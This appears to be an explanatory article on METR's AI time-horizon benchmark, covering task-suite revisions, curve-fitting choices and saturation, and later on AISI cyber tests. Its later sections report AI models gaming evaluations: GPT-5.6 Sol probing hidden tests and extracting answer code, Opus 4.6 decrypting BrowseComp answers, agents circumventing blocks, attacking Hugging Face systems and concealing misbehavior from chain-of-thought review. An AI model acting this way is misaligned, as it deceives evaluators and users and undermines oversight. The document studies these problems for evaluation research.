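The most direct way to compare scores from the two suites is to run the same models on both. This shows exactly how much each model's score changes, apart from random variation between runs. It doesn't give a conversion rate for other models, because the changes in METR's data range from −57% to +55%. In January, METR had not yet rerun Claude Opus 4.1, which had a horizon of 114 minutes on TH1. Its new score would be about 135 minutes if it gained as much as Claude Opus 4, or about 177 minutes if it gained as much as GPT-5.

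An evaluator can also use the tasks that the suites have in common. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of passes and fails. If an old model and a new one have attempted some of the same tasks, these tasks put both models on one scale, even if each has also attempted tasks that the other has not.

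The connection depends on the quality of the shared tasks. Most of the 102 unchanged tasks may be very short, and recent models nearly always pass such tasks, so they are little help in measuring how strong those models are. Correcting a task's scoring program effectively makes it a new task, so the evaluator can count it as shared only after rescoring the old runs.

Abilities estimated in this way have no natural unit. But when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their model to minutes, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. An evaluator could therefore track progress by plotting abilities when it doubts the human times, though it could no longer read the results as task lengths.

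The remaining method is a stitched trend, like METR's line back to 2019, which uses old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new scores for later models. The switch comes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, next to the models whose horizons fell most in the revision. GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds depends on the very short tasks, so the new suite would probably have left it almost unchanged. GPT-3.5's horizon might have dropped as GPT-4's did, in which case the stitched line is somewhat too flat. The stitched data also fit a straight line slightly less well, which could be due to a real acceleration or to a mismatch between the suites.

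None of these methods guarantees that a scale will keep its meaning when an evaluator extends it to much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising with the time humans take as it has so far. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply, and METR's standard curve would not show either. The same caution applies to the TH2 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026.

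### The criticism that too few tasks carried the 2025 trend

A month before the revision, the LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the most-discussed part of METR's chart was based on very little data. The best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four during 2025, but the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

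Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how this can affect a score. It passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes when METR first published it. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on hacking, in which case the low score would partly reflect a safety decision.

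With 14 tasks in that range, each task accounts for seven percentage points of the success rate there. If the horizon depended on these tasks alone, passing one more could lengthen it by almost 40%. The actual effect is smaller because METR fits the curve to the whole suite.

The post also argues that a company could raise its score by training on problems similar to the HCAST tasks, whose descriptions are public. It doesn't claim that any company has done this on purpose. Companies have a separate reason to train on programming and cybersecurity problems, because those skills are commercially valuable.

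The post also claims that METR's S-shaped curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee responded in the comments by fitting deliberately crude straight lines instead, and still found exponential growth. The employee thinks the trend arises because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores improve at a steady rate. The critic largely accepted that the choice of curve didn't matter.

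METR's staff acknowledged the shortage of tasks. One of the original paper's main authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate the time horizon. In the note that followed in January, METR explains that the team did only the work needed to establish a reliable long-run trend, because building tasks and timing people on them was very expensive. About 170 tasks had been enough, but the lack of tasks longer than two hours was "now becoming a problem".

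TH1.1 partly answers the criticism. The scores of all five 2025 models in METR's comparison rose on the larger suite, whereas they should have fallen on average if lucky passes on a few tasks had inflated them. But GPT-5's score rose by 55%, which confirms that individual scores were as uncertain as the critics thought.

The larger suite does less to address the worry about training, because the new tasks come from the same collection and cover the same fields. About 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public. METR found that leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, so leaked answers are probably not a large factor for those models. This doesn't rule out training on similar tasks. METR acknowledges that companies can train on anything a computer can grade, so a test has to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises to avoid overstating real-world ability.

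METR's progress report for December to February described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. In April 2026, other critics asked why METR, which had the money, had not added more long tasks. METR staff replied that money was not the only obstacle. Collecting even an incomplete set of human completion times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years, and most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is hard to turn into a self-contained task. METR had also built a set of long tasks with Epoch AI, but models could solve part of it before it was finished.

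## Models that solve almost every task: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, within weeks of METR's switch to the larger suite. METR first estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 11 hours and 59 minutes in early March. The corrected figure was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months before Opus 4.6. Lee reported in April that the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

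The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with very little evidence of where the model would start to fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, models' scores bunch together below the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further. METR's scale has no maximum, so a model's estimated horizon keeps rising as the model comes close to solving every task in the suite, but the estimate becomes less certain.

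### The regularization mistake

The March correction concerned the way METR fitted its curves. Until March 3, instead of simply looking for the best match to a model's passes and fails, METR's program maximized this quantity:

C × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − b²

The sum runs over all tasks and measures how well the curve fits. S is the share of runs the model passed on a task, p is the success rate the curve predicts for it, and w is the task's weight. The last term, the square of the slope b, penalizes steep curves, and a larger constant C weakens this penalty. METR had set C to 10, which made all its curves a little too flat.

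For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks that take people 70 minutes, and the suite has many tasks of about that length, so the curve has to go through that point. With a slope of 0.45, the curve falls to 50% at 9.9 hours. With a slope of 0.41, it falls to 50% at 12.2 hours, so a 9% smaller slope gives a 23% longer horizon.

For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the penalty shortened the estimate instead. Models in the middle of the range had many tasks on both sides of their horizons, so their estimates changed little.

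METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell by about 17%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. The penalty had distorted the estimates more as models improved, because the data constrained the curve less near the suite's longest tasks.

### How much the 12-hour figure depends on METR's choices

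Finding one mistake made METR look for other weaknesses. In an analysis published later in March, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under several other assumptions, most of them as reasonable as the ones it had used originally.

The S-shaped curve fits failures on easy tasks poorly. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail one. If a model fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, that failure lowers the measure of fit as much as ten results on tasks with even odds. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

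METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5. The method that best predicted results on groups of tasks METR had left out of the fit used the usual curve but gave all models the same slope. It put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly eight hours and 20 minutes.

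The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, whereas most models' horizons barely changed. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. METR regards the high scores as genuine, although all the RE-Bench tasks are public and their answers could have leaked. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The four are also optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. The 40% drop therefore mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

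The remaining check dealt with errors in the human times. METR could not remove these errors, so it added more at random, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. This estimate was 36% lower for Opus 4.6. The method is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon's change ranged from none to a 150% increase.

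| Basis of the estimate | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | about 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected regularization | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

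All these figures are inside the published interval, but every change to the corrected estimate lowers it. This suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low, even though the interval extends much further upwards. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, however, accounting for people's failed attempts made horizons longer. METR still considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

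### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next, stronger model, for a limited period, and it published the result on May 8. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR explained that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which makes measurements in that range unstable. It decided not to give precise figures above 16 hours for any model, and it added a warning to its time-horizon page the same day. METR said the suite could still detect a model far stronger than the publicly known ones, but that it could not support exact comparisons between models at that level or extrapolations from their scores.

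Mythos's interval is narrower than that of Opus 4.6, with an upper limit 6.5 times its lower limit rather than 13 times. This does not mean that METR knew the stronger model's horizon better, because METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which only redraws existing tasks, and none of those takes longer than 30 hours. The upper limits of 55 and 66 hours are therefore extrapolations that assume the success rate keeps falling along the same curve beyond the longest task.

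The lower limit of 8.5 hours is better supported, because the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and many shorter ones. Errors in the estimated times of the long tasks could still change it.

The two models' intervals also overlap almost completely. The evidence that Mythos was stronger is better than this overlap implies, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy suite would have helped both. METR wrote in its earlier note on the metric's limitations that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. It still saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

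### Why five long tasks cannot provide an upper limit

The five longest tasks can reveal little about the difference between a model with a 12-hour horizon and one with a 48-hour horizon. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, the formula gives the first model a 44% chance of solving a 16-hour task and the second a 72% chance. If all five tasks took 16 hours and each model tried each task once, the first would solve 2.2 on average and the second 3.6.

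A model with a 48-hour horizon is expected to solve only 1.4 more of the five tasks than a model with a 12-hour horizon, and chance alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of about one task. If a model solves three of the five, the evaluator has almost no reason to prefer either horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would get this result 27% of the time, and one with a 48-hour horizon would get it 29% of the time.

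With 50 tasks of this length instead of five, the two models would solve 22 and 36 on average, each with a standard deviation between three and four. An evaluator could then usually tell them apart.

Somewhat shorter tasks separate the two models a little better. On an eight-hour task, they would succeed 59% and 83% of the time, and the suite has 26 tasks between eight and 16 hours. But Opus 4.6's fitted curve was flatter than the curves in this example. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.41. With that slope, the two models' expected scores on the five longest tasks would be even closer together, at 2.3 and 3.3.

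A fixed task suite distinguishes models less well as they improve. When a model's time horizon rises from 12 hours to 48, its success rate on 16-hour tasks rises by 28 percentage points. Another fourfold increase, to 192 hours, would add only about 17 points, and the next would add about seven. Beyond some point, a few faulty tasks or unlucky runs affect a model's score more than a severalfold increase in its time horizon does.

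### Why more runs of the same tasks help little

METR could run each of the five longest tasks 100 times instead of six. That would measure the model's success rate on those tasks very accurately, but the horizon is meant to describe tasks of that length in general. If three of the five happen to suit the model, extra runs won't correct for that.

A model's runs on the same task often have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs either all passed or all failed for 83% of the model-task pairs in METR's data. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rates.

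Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, r, between runs of the same task. In estimating the average success rate across tasks, n runs of a task are worth as much as this many runs of different tasks:

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If r is 0.5, six runs count as about 1.7 independent runs, and no number of runs counts as more than two. In the example with five 16-hour tasks, unlimited runs would reduce the standard deviation from about 1.1 tasks to 0.8, while the expected difference between the models would remain only 1.4 tasks. Adding new tasks doesn't have this limit, which is why METR said it needed longer tasks.

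### Two later reanalyses of METR's data

METR's chart ended with Mythos in May 2026. Outside researchers have since tested how much its estimates depend on the statistical method and on the human completion times.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans with a spline, a flexible curve, that never goes down. Their second version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and between runs of the same task.

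They tested both versions by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. On all 12 accuracy measures, both versions predicted better on average than a strong baseline, the equal-slope version of METR's curve.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, where the spline follows a nearly flat stretch that METR's curve misses. For individual models, the improvement was usually too small to distinguish from chance. METR's curve and the two new versions are almost identical for the strongest models, so the work revises the results for GPT-4-era models much more than those for Opus 4.6 or Mythos.

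A better curve also can't make up for missing tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian have no data beyond 30 hours either. They assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound.

At the end of November, ErnestScribbler questioned the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with a margin of error on each task's time, which METR treats as exact, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

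Random errors in the task times widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%, because many of the errors cancel out when some tasks are listed as too long and others as too short. But systematic errors don't cancel, so if METR's contractors were all unusually slow or all unusually fast, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could then really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

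The doubling time is much more stable, because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings. If every estimate is multiplied by 2.3, growth from one hour to eight becomes growth from 2.3 hours to 18.4, which is still three doublings.

This protection disappears if the error depends on task length, and ErnestScribbler identified one such case but could not test it with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If its eight-hour tasks would have taken 16 hours for the people who did its one-hour tasks, a rise from one hour to eight would really be a rise from one hour to 16. That is four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time would be a quarter shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

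A reliable doubling time for the past also doesn't establish how fast scores will grow in the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data. The curves matched existing scores about equally well but predicted very different future scores. The latest scores would help most in telling the curves apart, but they are also the least certain. Writing about Opus 4.6, Lee similarly argued that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

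### Is the suite saturated at 80% or 95% success?

Some readers concluded from the Mythos result that the model had exceeded what METR's chart could measure. A few days after METR published the result, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at the arbitrary threshold of 50% success. He said the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%. He added that the main weakness of current AI is its unreliability, which a 50% threshold does not address.

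Marcus is right that the suite has more room to measure models at an 80% success rate. METR's March estimate of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The suite has many longer tasks on which the model succeeds less than 80% of the time, so an evaluator can see where its success rate drops below that level.

METR agrees that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. In its note on limitations, METR says that some work is worth handing to a model only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to notice.

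The 80% horizon is still imprecise, even though the suite has room above it. Reasonable ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results gave 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon depends on failures on very easy tasks and results on the longest tasks, as well as on tasks of about an hour.

Critics and METR disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. Moss argued that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. METR's own checks mostly indicated that they are too short. METR thinks they are pulled down by errors in the human times and by failures on easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve.

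Higher thresholds are also much more sensitive to broken tasks. Suppose 2% of tasks are impossible to pass because of faulty instructions or scoring. A model then has to pass almost 97% of the valid tasks to reach 95% overall. The table shows the effect on each horizon, assuming a slope of 0.6 and an evaluator who reads the horizon directly from the observed success rates.

| Required success rate | Effect of 2% broken tasks on the horizon |
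|---|---|
| 50% | 5% shorter |
| 80% | 11% shorter |
| 95% | 45% shorter |
| 99% | no model ever reaches the threshold |

High thresholds also require many more tasks. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 5% of the time, an evaluator would have to see it pass 59 different tasks of similar length without a failure. For a failure rate below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300, which matches METR's estimate for measuring a 99% horizon in each band of task length. TH1.1 has 162 tasks between one minute and 30 hours, or about 15 for each doubling of length.

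A 95% horizon would also be sensitive to slight changes in reliability. Opus 4.6's would be about five minutes on the fitted curve, which is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so such a change could move the horizon by a large factor.

The suite still has room to measure Mythos's 80% time horizon, but that doesn't put an upper limit on its 50% horizon. The suite can show that Mythos is unreliable on day-long tasks, but it can't rule out that the model completes half of all tasks that take people several days. Reliability matters more to someone deciding whether to delegate work, but judging a model's risks may require knowing the upper limit.

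On its time-horizon page, METR says it expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends are so similar. Their similarity is limited evidence for this, since both trends come from the same fitted curves.

Data from real work would be a better test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by the writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's figures on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that AI could complete inside the company at 80% success grew far more slowly than forecast. This supports Marcus's doubts about using the chart to predict practical usefulness. It doesn't show that reliability is the cause, because OpenAI's internal work is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and METR had already found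 that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

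## A model that cheats on the tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest and most capable model, before its release. The model cheated so often on METR's software tasks that its measured time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) published a short summary of the evaluation on June 26.

OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI also supplied instructions for using its Codex harness and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

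METR ran the model on the TH1.1 suite with its basic ReAct harness and published two examples of what it counted as cheating. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with this harness. METR did not publish the rate or a list of the affected tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the result.

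### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways, without running the model again.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

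A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model makes 100 runs on tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves the task honestly in 40 runs, fails honestly in 25 and cheats in 35. With a slope of 0.6, the formula for the success curve gives these horizons:

| Treatment of the 35 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 hours |
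| Discarded | 40 of 65 (62%) | 28 hours |
| Scored as successes | 75 of 100 (75%) | 57 hours |

METR's estimates are further apart than these, probably because the scoring also changes the slope of the curve. If a model cheats mostly on long tasks and the evaluator scores those runs as successes, few long tasks count as failures. The fitted curve then falls very slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The 270-hour estimate, nearly seven weeks of full-time work according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, is about nine times as long as METR's longest task.

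If the model cheats in all six runs of a task, discarding the cheating runs leaves no data on that task. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. A flaw in a task is present in every run, so a model that exploits it once may well do so each time.

The suite has few long tasks, so without some of them the fit relies more on shorter ones, most of which a strong model passes. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data provide no practical upper limit.

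### What each way of scoring assumes

To measure a model's ability, an evaluator needs to know how often it would have solved the tasks if it had not cheated. For tasks of a given length, let s be the share of runs that the model passes honestly and c the share in which it cheats. Let q be the chance that it would have solved the task honestly in a run where it cheated. Its success rate without cheating would then be:

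s + q × c

Scoring the cheating runs as failures sets q to zero, and scoring them as successes sets it to one. Discarding them assumes the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, so q is s / (1 − c), or 62% in the example. The runs do not reveal the true value of q.

Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often a model delivers the work it was asked for, since a run with cheating gives the user no valid solution. But it underrates the model's ability if the model takes shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done this. According to Transformer, OpenAI attributed the model's misbehavior in coding work to overeagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, either of which could lead a model to take shortcuts even on tasks it could solve.

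Discarding the runs in which the model cheated spares the evaluator from assigning them a result, but it biases the estimate if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review of the evidence written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the discarded runs would mostly be ones the model would have failed without cheating, and the remaining runs would make it look more capable than it is.

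Scoring cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the exploit, which can take skill. But the length of a task is the time people needed to solve it as intended. If a task takes people 16 hours and a skilled person could find the shortcut in one hour, a pass credits the model with 15 hours of work it did not do.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even the 11.3-hour estimate, the only one within the suite's reliable range, holds only if METR found the cheating and the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Its interval also overlaps heavily with Claude Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so it doesn't show which model was stronger.

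METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Even a rough calculation from the trend makes 270 hours implausible. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons double every 89 to 131 days, as METR's TH1.1 data suggest, the best model four and a half months later would have a horizon of about 25 to 35 hours.

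This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was judging, and cheating could have inflated them too. The trend can show that a result would be surprising, but an evaluator who relies on it may miss a model that really is far ahead. METR still considered the evidence sufficient to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

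### GPT-5.4 had a smaller version of the problem

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its time-horizon page in April 2026. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith) gives the model's horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The article is AI-generated, takes these figures from an unnamed observer and misdescribes what a time horizon is, so the figures are less certain than those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

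If the figures are right, the scoring determined whether GPT-5.4 ranked above or below Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. But GPT-5.4's higher estimate was only 2.3 times its lower one, compared with about 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and both GPT-5.4 estimates were below the suite's 16-hour limit. METR published a horizon for GPT-5.4, so it evidently trusted the measurement. A measurement can therefore still be useful when a model cheats on some runs. How useful it is depends on how many runs are affected and whether the evaluator has enough other tasks of similar length.

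### Why harder tasks would not solve the problem

METR needed longer tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview more precisely, but GPT-5.6 Sol's result doesn't show that the suite was too easy. Many of the tasks may still have been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to solve honestly, but because it cheated, a pass no longer showed that it had done the work. An evaluator with a saturated suite can still set a lower bound on a model's ability, but cheating can leave it unable to set either an upper or a lower bound.

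Longer tasks could also lead to more cheating. The researcher Kunvar Thaman built a benchmark that measures how often models exploit flaws in their tasks. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A longer task also tends to have more files, scoring code and steps, any of which may contain a flaw, so evaluators who add long tasks have to secure them too.

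### Stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed

A flaw in a task does not distort its scores until a model exploits it. Earlier models may have been unable to find the flaw, or may not have got far enough in the task to reach it. The task then seems sound, and its scores may be accurate for years.

METR removed or repaired tasks with easy shortcuts when it released TH1.1 in January 2026, but five months later GPT-5.6 Sol was still finding ways to cheat. New models can expose flaws in the scoring program, so a suite that was reliable for one generation of models may not be reliable for the next.

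Rogero describes several cases from 2026 that show how elaborate cheating has become. In one, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The model then searched for the encrypted answers and tried to decode them, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. The failures suggest that the exploit was close to the limit of the model's ability, and a stronger model might succeed more often.

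Cheating can also account for much of a high score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. This problem is worse for public benchmarks, whose solutions may be online, than for METR's suite, which is mostly private. But models can still access hidden tests or source code in a private suite, as METR's examples show.

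Stronger models are better able to cheat, but they don't necessarily cheat more often. Rogero found conflicting evidence on this. In Cursor's study, more capable models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark gave a similar result, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

In newer tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, which covered 25 scenarios, cheating rates also differed widely between companies. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Greater capability therefore doesn't inevitably lead to frequent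 cheating, and training probably matters a lot.

Even a low rate of cheating can distort a time horizon. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, so a model with a rate of 4.1% would cheat in about 41 of them. The five longest tasks in TH1.1 account for only 30 runs. If most of the cheating happened on those tasks, it would largely determine the model's score on tasks of that length.

### Do the instructions cause the cheating?

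METR cautions that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate might therefore have been different in the Codex harness or with other instructions.

OpenAI's tests indicate that METR's setup was not the only cause. OpenAI ran the model on samples of its employees' real coding work. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Transformer reports that such behavior was much more common than with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The rate isn't comparable with METR's, because ordinary work offers fewer chances to cheat and OpenAI also counted other kinds of misbehavior.

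If unclear instructions were the main cause of cheating, evaluators could fix the problem by stating the rules more clearly. METR tried this with earlier models in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
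| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating, and the cheating rate was highest with the most precise one. The differences between prompts may be due to chance. If METR made 20 runs with each prompt, for example, rates of 80% and 70% would differ by only two runs.

Newer models may follow such instructions better, and explicit bans on particular shortcuts may work better than general appeals. But an evaluator can only ban shortcuts it knows about, and describing a shortcut could draw a model's attention to it. Changing the instructions also makes scores harder to compare with those of models given the old instructions.

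### Repairing tasks and reviewing runs

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. If the model then solves the task honestly, scoring its earlier runs as failures underrated it, and if it fails, that scoring was correct. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating.

Evaluators have little time to repair tasks before a model's release. Repairs also change the task, so evaluators may have to rerun older models, some of which companies have withdrawn. And a model may find another flaw. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some ways of getting answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its AI agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently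 to cheat on their tests. Correcting one task's scoring program can't prevent such an attack.

Evaluators also review the runs. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious ones, and people make the final decision. Any cheating they miss counts as success and makes the horizon too long. In the example with 100 runs, suppose reviewers catch 25 of the 35 cases of cheating and score them as failures, but mistake the other 10 for honest passes. The success rate is then 50% instead of 40%, and the horizon is 16 hours instead of 10. Reviewers can also wrongly reject an unusual but legitimate solution, which makes the horizon too short.

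If METR missed some cases of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's true time horizon could be below 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's three estimates.

The chain of thought helps reviewers because models often write down what they are about to do. According to Rogero, 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. To catch the rest, reviewers have to check what the model did. The justifications can also mislead, since models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

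This evidence becomes less useful if AI companies penalize a model for writing about cheating, because the model may learn to leave this out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. But METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and both METR's observations and OpenAI's incident reports showed that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer points out that the model could have been either less aware of being tested or better at not revealing it.

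A fall in detected cheating is similarly hard to interpret. METR warned that if future models showed far less misbehavior, they might have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan measured low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may well reflect better training, but an evaluator would still have to check their passes on the longest tasks.

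## Counting steps as well as passes: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well AI models can attack computer systems. The government uses the results to prepare for new models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes related advice for businesses.

AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to retrieve a hidden "flag" by finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. In a cyber range, a simulated network, the model has to carry out a whole attack of many steps, and AISI counts how many of the steps it completes.

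### Why the short challenges ran out of difficulty

AISI grades its capture-the-flag challenges by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for 70 of the 96 challenges, which AISI uses for comparisons with older models:

| Level | Typical experience needed | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
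| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In December 2025, models solved apprentice-level challenges about half the time, and a model had solved an expert-level challenge for the first time that year, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By February 2026, all the leading models had fully solved the basic challenges, according to The Decoder. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

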